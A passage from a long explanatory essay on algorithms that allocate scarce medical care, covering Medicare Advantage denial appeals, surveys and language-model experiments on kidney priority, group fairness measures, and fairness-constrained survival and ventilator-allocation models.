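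The success rate of appeals also depends on the service. Insurers reversed 36% of appealed refusals for long-term hospitals and 43% for intensive rehabilitation, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed nursing-facility refusals, Becker's reports in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. A rate that high reflects badly on the first review, because whether a refused patient gets coverage then depends mostly on whether someone appeals.

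The sickest patients are probably the least likely to object. An appeal requires someone to read a letter, meet a deadline and collect records. Gary Bent could not read a calendar, but his wife could appeal on his behalf. A patient who lives alone or has dementia may have nobody to do this, and a patient close to death may die before the appeal is decided.

However, 36% of refusals for long-term hospitals were appealed, twice the rate for nursing facilities, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. Patients in long-term hospitals generally have several serious conditions. Perhaps hospital staff file more of these appeals because they have a patient they can't discharge. If so, a seriously ill patient's chance of appealing depends largely on whether someone else has the time and a reason to file the appeal.

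Insurers refused 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from patients who live in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everybody else. Some of these residents may have needed less extra care because they already had nurses nearby, but the inspector general asked CMS to find out why the gap is so large.

In December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group explored using machine learning to predict which refusals patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. The company could use such a model to correct likely mistakes early. It could also use one to approve care for patients likely to appeal and refuse it for others, which would improve its appeal statistics. A regulator could guard against this by having independent doctors review a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed.

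### Do the savings reach other patients?

Supporters of these systems have a reasonable argument. When Medicare pays for each service, doctors earn more by ordering more, and CMS cites an estimate that about a quarter of American health spending is waste. A patient loses little if an insurer refuses an injection that would not have helped. Software can also apply the same criteria to everyone and may find things that a tired reviewer misses. When one of UnitedHealthcare's models led to more refusals in testing, the company's staff said that reviewers were finding evidence against approval that they had previously missed.

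The evidence for consistency is weak so far. The 19 insurers' refusal rates for nursing facilities ranged from 0.4% to 23%, although all must cover what traditional Medicare covers. Differences among their members probably aren't large enough to explain that gap. Testing the argument about waste also requires data on what happened to people after a refusal, and neither the insurers nor CMS has published enough.

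Anyone who claims that refusing to pay for one patient's care frees money for another has to show where the money went. The equivalent claim about organs is easy to check, because when a surgeon declines a liver, the matching system offers it to the next candidate.

A Medicare Advantage plan gets the same monthly payment however much care its members use, according to the Medicare Rights Center, so the company keeps any money it saves on a nursing stay. CVS, another large insurer, calculated that it had saved more than $660 million in 2018 by refusing requests for inpatient facilities, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. In 2022, CVS postponed a plan to require fewer authorizations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

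Competition may push companies to pass some of this money on to members, and many plans offer extras such as dental care and gym memberships. But those extras go to members in general, while the refused care would have gone to people just out of hospital. Anyone who gives priority to the worst off should object to that exchange. An insurer also cannot justify a refusal by citing scarcity, because the law requires it to cover necessary care. It has to argue that the patient doesn't need the stay. The Minnesota plaintiffs argue that they overpaid for their plans and want the court to count part of their premiums as damages (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

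In the six-state pilot, Medicare keeps the savings after paying its contractors. This may help taxpayers or the programme's finances, but in traditional Medicare an injection refused to one patient does not go to another who is waiting for it. Supporters of the pilot therefore have to argue that the refused treatments do not work well enough, which would be a sufficient reason to refuse them even if money were unlimited.

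Arkansas has the best claim to real scarcity. If a state gives home care a fixed budget, an hour taken from one person could pay for an hour for someone who needs it more. A budget limit can create scarcity as real as a shortage of beds if the payer can show that the limit is fixed and identify who gains from the cuts, although the legislature still chose that limit.

### Independent checks

An appeal can correct one person's hours of care, but it will rarely reveal that software has miscoded a diagnosis for everyone who has it. The Federation of American Scientists' *FairCare Verification* (2026), a policy memo by Y. Tony Yang, proposes outside checks on the algorithms that private insurers use when they run Medicaid for a state. The main checks would be Community Algorithmic Impact Statements and audits led by nurses. Yang would also add protections for patients who want an explanation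 or an appeal, and limits on other uses of their data. He argues that federal agencies and state contracts could introduce these measures without a new law.

Nurses are sensible auditors because they see whether a patient can manage on the hours the software allows. If nurses in Arkansas had compared the algorithm's results with their own assessments for people with cerebral palsy before the launch, they might well have noticed the miscoding. An audit could also test insurers' efficiency claims, which Yang says they often make without independent validation.

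Nobody has yet tested Yang's proposal either. It would require money and nurses' time, both of which are short in Medicaid, and auditors whom an insurer pays or selects may be reluctant to criticise that insurer. The proposal also deals mainly with Medicaid, so it would affect nH Predict and the six-state pilot only if companies chose to build all their products to the same standard. Auditors would also need the underlying data, which the Minnesota court has let UnitedHealth keep to itself.

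## Can an algorithm learn fairness from people's judgements?

Auditing an algorithm can reveal a miscoded diagnosis, but not how much a year on the waiting list should count relative to a year of age. To set such weights, some researchers propose showing volunteers pairs of patients, recording whom each volunteer would treat, and fitting a formula to the answers. A transplant service could then use the formula to rank real patients roughly as the volunteers would. The ranking depends heavily on who the volunteers are and which choices the researchers offer them.

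### How choices become weights

*Who should be prioritized for renal transplantation?* (Clark, Leech and colleagues, 2012) used this method, known as a discrete choice experiment, with 908 UK kidney patients, 113 health professionals, 48 donors or relatives of donors, and 41 carers. Each respondent answered nine questions. Each question described two hypothetical patients who needed the same kidney but differed in waiting time, tissue match, age, number of dependants and other illnesses, and respondents had to pick one.

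The analysis assumes that people behave as if they were adding up points for each patient. For the patients' answers, part of the sum came out as:

points = 0.0443 × years waited + 0.0635 × dependants − 0.0069 × age + …

If two patients have the same total, the formula predicts that respondents will split about evenly. The larger the difference between the totals, the more respondents it predicts will choose the patient with the higher one. A computer searches for the weights that best fit the respondents' choices.

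Points have no natural unit, so Clark and colleagues divided each weight by the weight for a year of waiting. Being a year younger is worth 0.0069 ÷ 0.0443, or about 0.16 years of waiting. A 20-year-old who has waited two years would therefore tie with an otherwise identical 45-year-old who has waited about six. The table gives other advantages in years of waiting.

| Advantage over the other patient | All patients | Ethnic minority patients | Health professionals |
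|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years younger | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| One more dependant | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Favourable rather than poor tissue match | 4.2 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Moderate rather than severe disease affecting life expectancy | 15.3 | 10.3 | 19.4 |
| Moderate rather than severe disease affecting quality of life | 4.2 | 6.2 | 9.0 |

Severe disease affecting life expectancy meant a heart attack, a stroke or diabetes with complications. Under the patients' own weights, someone with one of these would have to wait about 15 years longer to get the same priority as someone with only high blood pressure or obesity. No patient in the questions had waited more than ten years, so the exact figure is an extrapolation. Still, kidney patients clearly gave much lower priority to people with these serious illnesses.

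The formula correctly predicted 63% of the choices, compared with about half for random guessing. It describes the general tendency of a large group and would often be wrong about a particular respondent's choices.

The researchers also decided what the formula could contain. In a pilot, some respondents objected to counting whether a patient had a job, so the researchers dropped the question. Respondents ranked self-inflicted illness and failure to follow treatment highly, but the researchers left these out too, after medical professionals advised that they were not very relevant to kidney transplants. Many pilot respondents felt uncomfortable choosing, but Clark and colleagues did not offer a "cannot decide" option, because doctors with one kidney to allocate have to decide and because respondents might have used it to avoid a hard question. That is defensible, but as a result the formula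 does not reflect how unsure people were.

### Whose judgements?

In the UK study, the professionals gave youth three times as much weight as the patients did. Clark and colleagues warn that if professionals' preferences prevailed, allocation might not adequately reflect what patients want.

The public differs from doctors as well. *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* (Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues, 2016) analysed 1,267 online questionnaires completed by lay people, general practitioners, medical students and other health workers in Switzerland. One scenario had 100 kidneys for 500 patients. Among lay people, 84% thought it fair to treat the sickest first, and 70% thought a waiting list was fair. Persad and colleagues exclude both principles from their own system. Among general practitioners, 80% approved of allocating by prognosis, 75% of treating the sickest first, and 73%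 of a mixture of youth, prognosis and a lottery. When asked to name the single fairest rule for kidneys, general practitioners most often chose the mixture.

The Swiss public wanted the sickest to come first, while UK kidney patients put people with severe disease far behind, but the two surveys described illness differently. The Swiss survey defined the sickest as those who needed the organ most urgently, whereas the UK survey described other diseases that would shorten a recipient's life. A seriously ill person can easily fit both descriptions, so whether respondents' judgements move her up or down the list may depend on which description the researchers used.

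Buhr, Huynh and colleagues (2024), in *Health Professional vs Layperson Values and Preferences on Scarce Resource Allocation*, surveyed 1,067 lay people and 478 health professionals in the United States about who should get life support if Covid-19 caused a shortage. The survey ran online between May and September 2020. Both groups strongly agreed that a policy should save as many lives as possible. They differed more over taking life support away from one patient to give it to another who was more likely to survive. On a scale from 1 to 10, professionals averaged 6.4 and lay people 5.4, almost exactly the midpoint. Neither group thought that age or disability should make much difference.

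Age mattered a good deal more to participants in *Fairness preferences over allocation of scarce medical resources* (Yang, Melkonyan and Safra, 2025). The study surveyed 301 people repeatedly from 2020 to 2022 about allocating medical resources between two patients of different ages. It analysed their answers as a weighted lottery, in which a patient with a stronger claim gets a better chance. Of the participants, 63% favoured better odds for the younger patient, 17% favoured equal odds and 20% favoured better odds for the older one. The two surveys may differ because people who rate age as unimportant in the abstract still use it when a question draws their attention to it, or because the surveys reached different people.

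The support for drawing lots is also surprising, because the Swiss respondents rated a lottery as one of the least fair principles. But they were rating a plain lottery, which gives a patient close to death the same chance as everyone else. A weighted lottery avoids that objection and still gives some chance to the patient whom most people would pass over.

### From a survey to software

Rachel Freedman and colleagues (2020) showed how to build such judgements into software for kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors with each other. The software looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and often several sets tie.

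The researchers compared eight kinds of patient, who were either 30 or 70 years old, had either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and were either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Their 289 respondents considered all 28 possible pairs, according to *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025).

The next step is to give each kind of patient a score so that the scores reproduce people's choices. In a common version, the share of people who choose P over Q equals P's score divided by the sum of the two scores. If 75% choose P, P's score must be three times Q's. The software needs only one number for each kind of patient.

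Suppose two sets of swaps would each allow three transplants. If the patients' scores add up to 5.0 in the first set and 4.9 in the second, the software chooses the first. This is a modest use of public opinion, because it only breaks ties that the computer would otherwise break arbitrarily and never reduces the number of transplants.

A tie-break turns a slight preference into a fixed rule. If 51% of people would choose one kind of patient over another, the first kind wins every tie between the two. Software could instead draw lots in proportion to the scores, as in a weighted lottery, so that a narrow majority would give only a slight advantage.

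### What a weighted sum leaves out

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Vijay Keswani and colleagues interviewed people about their reasons for choices like these. Participants sometimes changed their minds or lacked confidence in their answers, and used rules of thumb that a weighted sum does not capture well.

The UK formula shows the last problem. It gives a fourth dependant as much weight as the first, but a person might reasonably care only whether a patient has any dependants, not how many. Someone else might consider drinking only when the patients are about the same age. Designers can add terms for such rules if they know about them, but each added term needs more answers to estimate. Different people also use different rules, and the average of several sensible rules may be one that nobody holds.

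It is even harder to learn from people who change their minds. If a volunteer chooses one patient today and the other next month, a formula fitted to both answers treats the difference as noise. The volunteer may have thought more carefully the second time or may have been tired, and the record of choices doesn't show which.

People can also be undecided for different reasons. Duncan McElfresh and colleagues (2021) asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, and let them flip a coin instead of choosing. The participants' indecision fitted more than one explanation, including that the patients seemed too similar or that both deserved the kidney. A lottery suits two very similar patients, but someone who hesitates because both have strong and quite different claims may want more information or a discussion with colleagues.

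### Do people want a machine to decide?

In an online pilot survey, Max Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues (2023) asked 172 lay people in the UK about using AI to allocate livers. About seven in ten found it acceptable. They tended to think AI would be more consistent and less biased than people, but worried it would dehumanise health care and miss important details of a case.

The US survey about life support found distrust of human decision-makers too. Some respondents wrote that they trusted their own doctors but not necessarily administrators, the government or clinicians they did not know. Both lay people and professionals strongly favoured committees that would decide without knowing the patients' identities. Such a committee offers some of the impartiality people hope for from software, so they may want impartiality without wanting a machine to decide.

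Neither survey shows how people react when a decision goes against them. An impartial rule is easier to accept in a questionnaire than after being passed over for a liver. A formula fitted to public opinion would not by itself have given Sarah Meredith the explanation or the appeal she wanted from the UK liver service.

### Asking a language model

A general-purpose language model might seem to make surveys unnecessary, because it learned from text full of people's moral judgements. Dickerson and colleagues tested nine such models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on kidney choices that volunteers had made in earlier studies. Euronews' *Who deserves a transplant?* (2026) brought the work to the public in September, but wrongly presented it as a contrast between AI and human doctors. The volunteers had no specified medical training, according to *Who gets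 the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), written for Penn State University, where most of the researchers work.

In the first experiment, each model chose between the same 14 pairs of patients 60 times. The patients differed in age, daily drinks and number of dependants. When only age or drinking differed, the models almost always chose as most people did. When only the number of dependants differed, the models disagreed with one another, and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the patient with fewer. Each model's answers also varied much less than people's. Across the 14 pairs, 17% of human answers went to the less popular patient, compared with 0.2% to 6% of the models' answers, depending on the model.

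The researchers then gave the models Freedman's eight kinds of patient. All the models ranked the same two kinds highest and the same two lowest as people did. For the other four, people generally gave age more weight than drinking, and many of the models did the reverse. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, whatever the patients' age or health. People were more flexible, and might choose an older patient if the younger one both drank heavily and had had cancer.

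A third set of questions covered cases on which people had disagreed. The models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours the patient would work afterwards, and less to time on the waiting list and obesity.

Some of the models' rankings also depended on how the questions were presented. Describing the second patient first changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's usual choice in five of the 14 pairs, but did not change Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices. When the researchers asked each question in a new conversation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from ranking patients mainly by drinking to ranking them mainly by age. A hospital could therefore change which patients it prioritises by changing a setting that looks purely technical.

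### Coin flips and blame

Dickerson and colleagues found that the models almost never chose to flip a coin when given the option, though people often did. Rewording the option, for instance as a need for more information, made little difference.

A later experiment seems to show the opposite. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, in 19 configurations. The models had to choose which of two patients should get a kidney. A doctor expected both to do equally well after a transplant, but one had smoked, drunk heavily or abused drugs before stopping. The models chose at random in 82.6% of trials, while 67.6% of people asked the same question in an earlier study gave the kidney to the other patient.

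Hosseini and colleagues tried the wording "flip a coin" in their experiment, and the models still chose at random, so the phrase does not explain the difference. They point instead to their scenario, in which the two patients had the same prognosis and differed only in blame. In the earlier questions, a model could have treated heavy drinking as a sign that the transplant was more likely to fail. The two experiments also used mostly different models, and the newer ones may behave differently.

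In a related set of questions, the models rated patients' responsibility for their risky habits at 4.43 out of 5, almost the same as the human average of 4.42. But they rated deciding on that basis as much more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 against 3.9. The models' choices also depended more on whether the patient had known the risk. Models that answered without first writing out their reasoning chose the patient without the habit in 37% of trials when the other patient had known the risk, but in only 13% when that patient had no easy way of finding out. People's answers hardly changed between the two cases.

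Hosseini and colleagues repeated the test with a costly lung cancer treatment for patients who would otherwise live about three more weeks. In only 12% of trials, the models gave the treatment to the non-smoker because of the other patient's smoking. Unfortunately, this version had no human comparison, although it is the closest of these experiments to the situation of a dying patient.

The models are not less fair just because they disagree with the public here. Organ services leave blame out of their rankings, so the models' answers are closer to official practice than the volunteers' are. But that does not make a language model a suitable allocator. A transplant service that wants to ignore past smoking can leave it out of a formula and know that it has no direct effect, but it would have to keep testing a language model to learn whether smoking still changed the answer. One of the 12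 models, Llama 4 Scout, almost always chose the patient without the habit.

### Training a model on people's answers

Developers can also train a language model to copy a particular group's choices. Dickerson and colleagues took four models with publicly available weights and trained them further on 3,960 choices, 30 from each of 132 people. They tested the models on ten more choices from each person. The most accurate, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58% to 77% accuracy. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple questions, reached 78% after learning from the same answers. Hospital staff could print a small tree and debate it, so it is hard to see what the language model would add.

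The training was less successful at reproducing people's indecision. None of the models flipped a coin before training, and afterwards they did so roughly as often as people did. But more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

### Agreement and justice

There are good reasons to listen to public opinion. Krütli and colleagues point out that in a democracy, decisions about who gets treatment will not last unless a majority accepts them. They think it unwise to ignore the gap between what ethicists recommend and what people call fair. Surveys can also correct experts who assume that everyone shares their priorities, such as the UK professionals' strong preference for the young.

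A formula can match a survey perfectly and still be unjust. Two-thirds of the volunteers would have given the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit, even though the other patient had given up the habit and would do just as well. If two-thirds had preferred patients of their own religion, no transplant service would add religion to its score for that reason. Before the formula is fitted, somebody has to decide which preferences may count, and that is the kind of moral judgement the method was supposed to draw from the public. Clark and colleagues made several such decisions when they chose the questions.

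The other danger is that a fitted formula gives most influence to the largest group and hides the disagreement of smaller ones. In the UK survey, 96 of the 908 patients belonged to ethnic minorities. As a group they gave tissue match almost no weight, perhaps because few donors come from their communities, which makes a close match harder to find. Suppose one patient has a favourable match, while another has a poor match and has waited three years longer. Under the weights fitted to all the patients, the match is worth 4.2 years of waiting, so the first patient has priority. Under the minority patients' weights it is worth half a year, so the second patient does.

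Seriously ill people face the same risk. The Swiss researchers drew their lay respondents mainly from a panel of people aged 25 to 65, which leaves out most of the ages at which serious illness is common. Healthier respondents were also somewhat more likely to approve of allocating kidneys and hospital beds by the mixture of youth, prognosis and a lottery. The effect was modest, but it is the one to fear, since a rule that favours patients with a good prognosis does little harm to healthy people.

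Surveying only patients would not solve this. Just over half of the patients in the UK study already had a working transplant, and as a group the patients put people with severe heart disease, stroke or diabetes so far back in the queue that no minority could have outvoted them. Researchers could recruit more people with these conditions and publish their weights separately. If the sickest patients' weights differ sharply from everyone else's, a service should review the rule rather than average the weights together.

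## Can fairness be measured and built into an allocation algorithm?

A formula can match people's judgements closely and still make more mistakes about some patients than about others. Statisticians check for this by comparing the formula's results across groups, such as Black and White patients or patients over and under 65. Some researchers also build this comparison into a model's training, so that the computer searches for a formula that predicts well and treats the groups alike.

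### Four ways to compare groups

If a hospital flags some patients for a scarce service and later learns who needed it, the hospital can calculate four quantities for each group.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What a patient could complain of if it differs between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | flagged patients ÷ all patients | "People like me get this care less often." |
| False negative rate (FNR) | patients who needed it but got no flag ÷ all who needed it | "I needed it, and the score was more likely to miss me." |
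| False positive rate (FPR) | flagged patients who did not need it ÷ all who did not need it | "People in that group more often get places they don't need." |
| Calibration | of patients given a 30% risk, the share who turn out to need it | "My 30% means more danger than theirs." |

Selection rates are the easiest measure to compare between groups because the comparison doesn't require knowing who needed care. But Chen and Marrero (2024) point out in *A Survey on Optimization and Machine Learning-Based Fair Decision Making in Healthcare* that equal rates ignore real differences in need. If a disease hits one group harder, that group should get more of the vaccine.

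*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) warns that calibration is not enough to prevent discrimination. Suppose 20 patients in a group of 100 need palliative care, but the hospital's records on the group are so thin that its model gives everyone in it a 20% risk. The model is perfectly calibrated for the group, but if the hospital offers care only to patients with a risk above 30%, it misses all 20.

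### Why the measures conflict

A hospital might hope to equalise everything in the table, but arithmetic usually prevents it. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), Chouldechova's study of software that predicts which defendants will reoffend, gives the relationship:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of the group who need the resource. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged patients who need it. PPV is the counterpart of calibration for a yes-or-no score.

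The formula follows from counting patients. Out of every 100 patients, 100 × p need the resource, and the score correctly flags a fraction 1 − FNR of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. Dividing the number of mistaken flags by the number of patients who don't need the resource gives the FPR. In the example below, PPV is 80% and FNR is 20% in both groups, but need is more common in group A.

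| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Need the service | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, and need it | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged, but don't need it | 10 | 4 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 4 of 80 = 5% |

Among patients who don't need the service, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in the other group. Yet flagged patients are equally likely to need the service in both groups, and the score misses the same share of patients in need in each.

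Even if an algorithm has the same error rates in two groups, its flags can mean different things in each. *Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020) gives the example of a test with a false negative rate and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, for an outcome that happens to 20% of one group and 30% of the other. Half of the flagged patients in the first group have the outcome, against about 63% in the second. With equal error rates, a flag can mean the same thing in both groups only if prediction is perfect or the outcome is equally common in both.

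Unequal error rates therefore don't prove that a model is faulty. Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues (2024), in *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)*, simulated two million patients and predicted their outcomes with the same formula that had generated them, so calibration was perfect. At a 10% cut-off, the model still missed 58% of cases in a group where 7% of patients had the outcome, and 22% in a group where 13% did. Different death rates may also partly explain why a palliative-care model studied by Teeple and colleagues missed a larger share of deaths among Black patients. Ladin and colleagues recommend judging a model's validity by its calibration and by how well it ranks patients, since neither depends on how common the outcome is.

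That advice is sensible for testing a model, but it doesn't address the patient's concern, because someone in the simulated low-risk group who needed help was still far more likely to go without it. The hospital could use a different cut-off for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a calibrated score for two groups in which 50% and 30% of people have the outcome. With a common cut-off of 50%, the score misses 28% of cases in the first group and 53% in the second. Lowering the second group's cut-off to 30% reduces its missed cases to 27%. But then a patient with a 35% risk in the second group gets the service, while one with a 45% risk in the first does not.

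A hospital can also improve some of these numbers without helping anybody. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* shows that less accurate predictions can lower a group's false positive rate. Screening many more healthy people from that group would also lower the rate, by enlarging its denominator, even if the hospital flagged just as many people by mistake.

### Which measure suits a fixed supply?

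Paulus and Kent distinguish predictions that patients want to be accurate from predictions that they want to be high or low. A man deciding with his doctor whether to have a prostate biopsy wants the most accurate estimate of his cancer risk, while a patient competing for an intensive-care bed wants whatever estimate puts her first. They call the second kind of prediction "polar" and argue that questions of fairness apply to these predictions because patients' interests conflict.

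With a fixed supply, the false negative rate, meaning the share of people in need who don't get a place, comes closest to measuring what is at stake. Suppose again that there are two groups, A and B, and that the hospital has 42 places and can tell exactly who needs one. Equal selection rates would give each group 21 places. Everyone in need in group B would get a place, and one more would go to somebody who doesn't need it, but only 42% of those in need in group A would get one. Giving A 30 places and B 12 would serve 60% of those in need in each group.

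The false positive rate matters less in allocating care than in a courtroom. A defendant whom software wrongly rates as dangerous may lose his freedom, but a patient who gets an unneeded place loses little. The harm falls on the next patient in line, who could belong to either group. Palliative care is a partial exception, because some of the cancer patients in Ray's interviews feared that their doctors would give up on them if their predicted risk of death was high.

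The value of equal false negative rates depends on how well need is defined. They are also of little use in allocating organs, because everyone on a liver waiting list needs a liver and most of the argument is about how urgently. A transplant service ranks everyone on one list, so it would do better to check calibration in each group and then compare the chances of a transplant among patients who are equally ill.

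The denominator used to measure fairness can change who gets what. *Fair and Diverse Allocation of Scarce Resources* (Anahideh, Kang and Nezami, 2020) describes a method for sharing Covid-19 vaccines among Chicago neighbourhoods. By September 2020, Black residents made up 30.9% of the city's population and 42.8% of its Covid-19 deaths. Sharing doses equally per resident would ignore that difference. The method therefore considers doses per person exposed to the virus as well as doses per resident, and limits how far each can vary. It assumes that exposure depends on a person's social group and not on where they live. This simplifies the calculation but is hard to believe of an infectious disease.

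### The price of fairness

Limits like these can reduce the number of people who get help. Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Fairness and Utilization in Allocating Resources with Uncertain Demand*, measure the loss. They call an allocation fair if a person who needs the resource has the same chance of getting it in every group, and they let a planner set a maximum gap, α, between those chances. Then:

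price of fairness = most people helped with no limit ÷ most people helped within the limit

A price of 1 means that fairness requires no sacrifice. The paper's example concerns generators for two villages, but the same numbers apply to two hospitals that share two ventilators and must place them before knowing who will fall ill. In any week, hospital A has a 40% chance of having two patients who need a ventilator, and otherwise has none. Hospital B has a 70% chance of having three, and otherwise has none.

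| Ventilators at A and B | Patients helped per week, on average | Chance for a patient in need at A | Chance for a patient in need at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 1.4 | 0% | 67% |
| 1 and 1 | 1.1 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 and 0 | 0.8 | 100% | 0% |

Sending both machines to B helps the most people but leaves A's patients with no chance. If the planner allows a gap of at most 20 percentage points, only the even split qualifies, and the price of fairness is 1.4 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.27. A limit of 10 percentage points would rule out all three options.

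The planner can do better with a lottery that sends both ventilators to B in one week out of five, chosen at random, and otherwise places one at each hospital. Every patient in need then has a 40% chance of getting one. The average number of patients helped rises to 1.16 a week, and the price of fairness falls to about 1.21. This is a practical argument for lotteries, which ethicists usually defend on grounds of equal respect.

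Donahue and Kleinberg also showed that when planners can divide the resource or use a lottery, the price of fairness is never more than 1/α, where α is the fairness limit. A 20-point limit could therefore at worst cut the number helped to a fifth. For some common patterns of demand the price is exactly 1, meaning the limit does not reduce the number helped at all. But the model treats all patients within a group as interchangeable. It also takes the supply as given, though Donahue and Kleinberg acknowledge that a planner might try to get more ventilators.

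### Penalties in a survival model

In October 2019, Maryland began using an AI system to rank people waiting for places in a Medicaid programme that provides care outside nursing homes. The system ranked them by how soon it predicted they would enter a nursing home, whereas such programmes had traditionally admitted whoever had waited longest. Keya, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Equitable Allocation of Healthcare Resources with Fair Cox Models*, proposed a way to make such rankings fairer.

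They started from the Cox model, the method behind the MELD liver score. Normally the computer picks the weights that fit past cases best. Keya and colleagues had it minimise a sum instead:

misfit to past cases + λ × unfairness

The number λ (lambda) sets how much accuracy the designers will give up for fairness. They tried three definitions of unfairness. The first penalises large differences in predicted risk between similar people, the second penalises any group whose average predicted risk is far from the overall average, and the third compares subgroups such as older women and younger men. For each definition, they chose the fairest model that lost no more than 5% on a standard measure of accuracy, the share of pairs of people that the model puts in the right order.

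Because data on Medicaid waiting lists are not public, the researchers tested the method on records of defendants and on a study of 7,874 patients that tracked deaths. In the patient data, the ordinary model put about 80% of pairs in the right order, and the model with the group penalty did so for about 78%. The penalty cut the largest ratio of average predicted risk between any two subgroups by age and sex from about 17 to about 2. The penalised models did better on two other measures of accuracy when tested on new patients, probably because the penalty kept them from fitting quirks of the training data.

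The loss of accuracy looks small, but the groups in this test were people over 65 and everyone else. Older people do die sooner, so part of the gap that the penalty removed was real. A service that used such a model to put those in most danger first would move some older patients behind younger ones in less danger. The group penalty pulls average predictions together whether or not the groups' needs differ, so it has the same weakness as equal selection rates. It makes more sense when the designers have reason to think that past unfairness caused the difference in the data.

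### A ventilator policy that learns

Li, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Healthcare Resources*, trained a program to decide each day which patients should get a hospital's ventilators. Its decisions were based on the condition of everyone who needed one, instead of scoring patients one at a time. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out decisions and adjusts to rewards and penalties. This one gained a point for each patient who left hospital alive after ventilation, and lost a point for each patient who died or went without. One version also lost points when the ethnic mix of patients who got ventilators moved away from the mix of those who needed them.

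The researchers used 11,773 real intensive-care admissions from March 2020 to January 2023, training the program on the earlier ones and testing it on the later ones. All of these patients had received a ventilator, so the shortage was simulated. The table shows results with 40 ventilators available, and 85 were needed on the busiest day. A survival score of 100% means that as many patients survived as would have with no shortage.

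| Rule | Survival score | Black patients who got a ventilator | White patients who got a ventilator | Lowest group's rate ÷ highest group's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 75.2% | 75.7% | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Youngest first | 77.2% | 81.7% | 72.9% | 86.4% |
| SOFA (organ-failure score) | 80.9% | 73.6% | 79.1% | 92.4% |
| SOFA, other illnesses and age | 82.0% | 74.3% | 78.8% | 90.7% |
| Learned, no fairness penalty | 84.8% | 72.5% | 84.5% | 86.9% |
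| Learned, with fairness penalty | 85.4% | 80.0% | 82.8% | 95.2% |

Without the penalty, the program saved more lives than any existing rule but also had the widest gap between Black and White patients. The penalty removed most of that gap without reducing the number of lives saved in the simulation. Equal selection rates are a reasonable test here because doctors had already decided that every patient in the data needed a ventilator.

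The simulation assumed that anyone refused a ventilator would die, though the researchers report similar results under a milder assumption. A bigger concern is that the penalty covered only ethnicity, while the program could use each patient's other illnesses, including dementia, metastatic cancer and paralysis. In 2020, disability groups had objected to counting several of these conditions. With the same number of machines, the program got ventilators to about 82% of patients and the lottery to 76%, presumably because the program favoured people who would need one for a shorter time. A Tennessee hospital could adopt this program, report nearly equal rates by ethnicity, and still break the state's 2020 settlement, which bars giving patients lower priority because their age or disability means they would need a ventilator for longer.

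This is hard to check by reading the program, which weighs 38 facts about each patient against everyone else's. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage*, Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2021) looked for a rule that staff could read. They used records of 807 Covid-19 patients on ventilators in the Bronx, 543 of whom had died although the hospitals never ran out of ventilators. Under their simplest rule, patients with a SOFA score of 11 or more do not get a ventilator, and patients who score 10 or more when doctors reassess them after two and five days lose theirs.

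In a simulation with 180 ventilators, the shortage caused about 42 extra deaths under first come, first served, 40 under New York State's official guideline and 31 under the simple rule. With a version that had no limit on its complexity, there were about 26, so the simple rule achieved most of the improvement. Adding age and other illnesses to the simple rule brought no significant gain. This weakens the claim that hospitals must consider them to save lives, although 807 patients may be too few to reveal a modest benefit. Such rules may also work poorly in other settings. When Li and colleagues tried a related rule based on age, body mass index and SOFA, it did barely better than a lottery.

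### Should race be an input?

Li's fairness penalty requires knowing patients' ethnicity. Whether an allocation algorithm should use such information is one of the most disputed questions in the field.

The case for including race in a risk model rests on a principle that Ladin and colleagues call "equal treatment for equal risk". They give the example of prediabetes, where Black patients are about 35% more likely than White patients to develop diabetes. If a health system offered a lifestyle programme to the quarter of patients its model ranked at highest risk, Black patients would make up 31% of that group with race left out of the model and 51% with race included. The model without race underestimates Black patients' risk, so it ranks some White patients ahead of Black patients who are at higher risk. Race is a proxy for causes that the record doesn't contain, including the effects of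 racism, and doesn't itself cause the extra risk.

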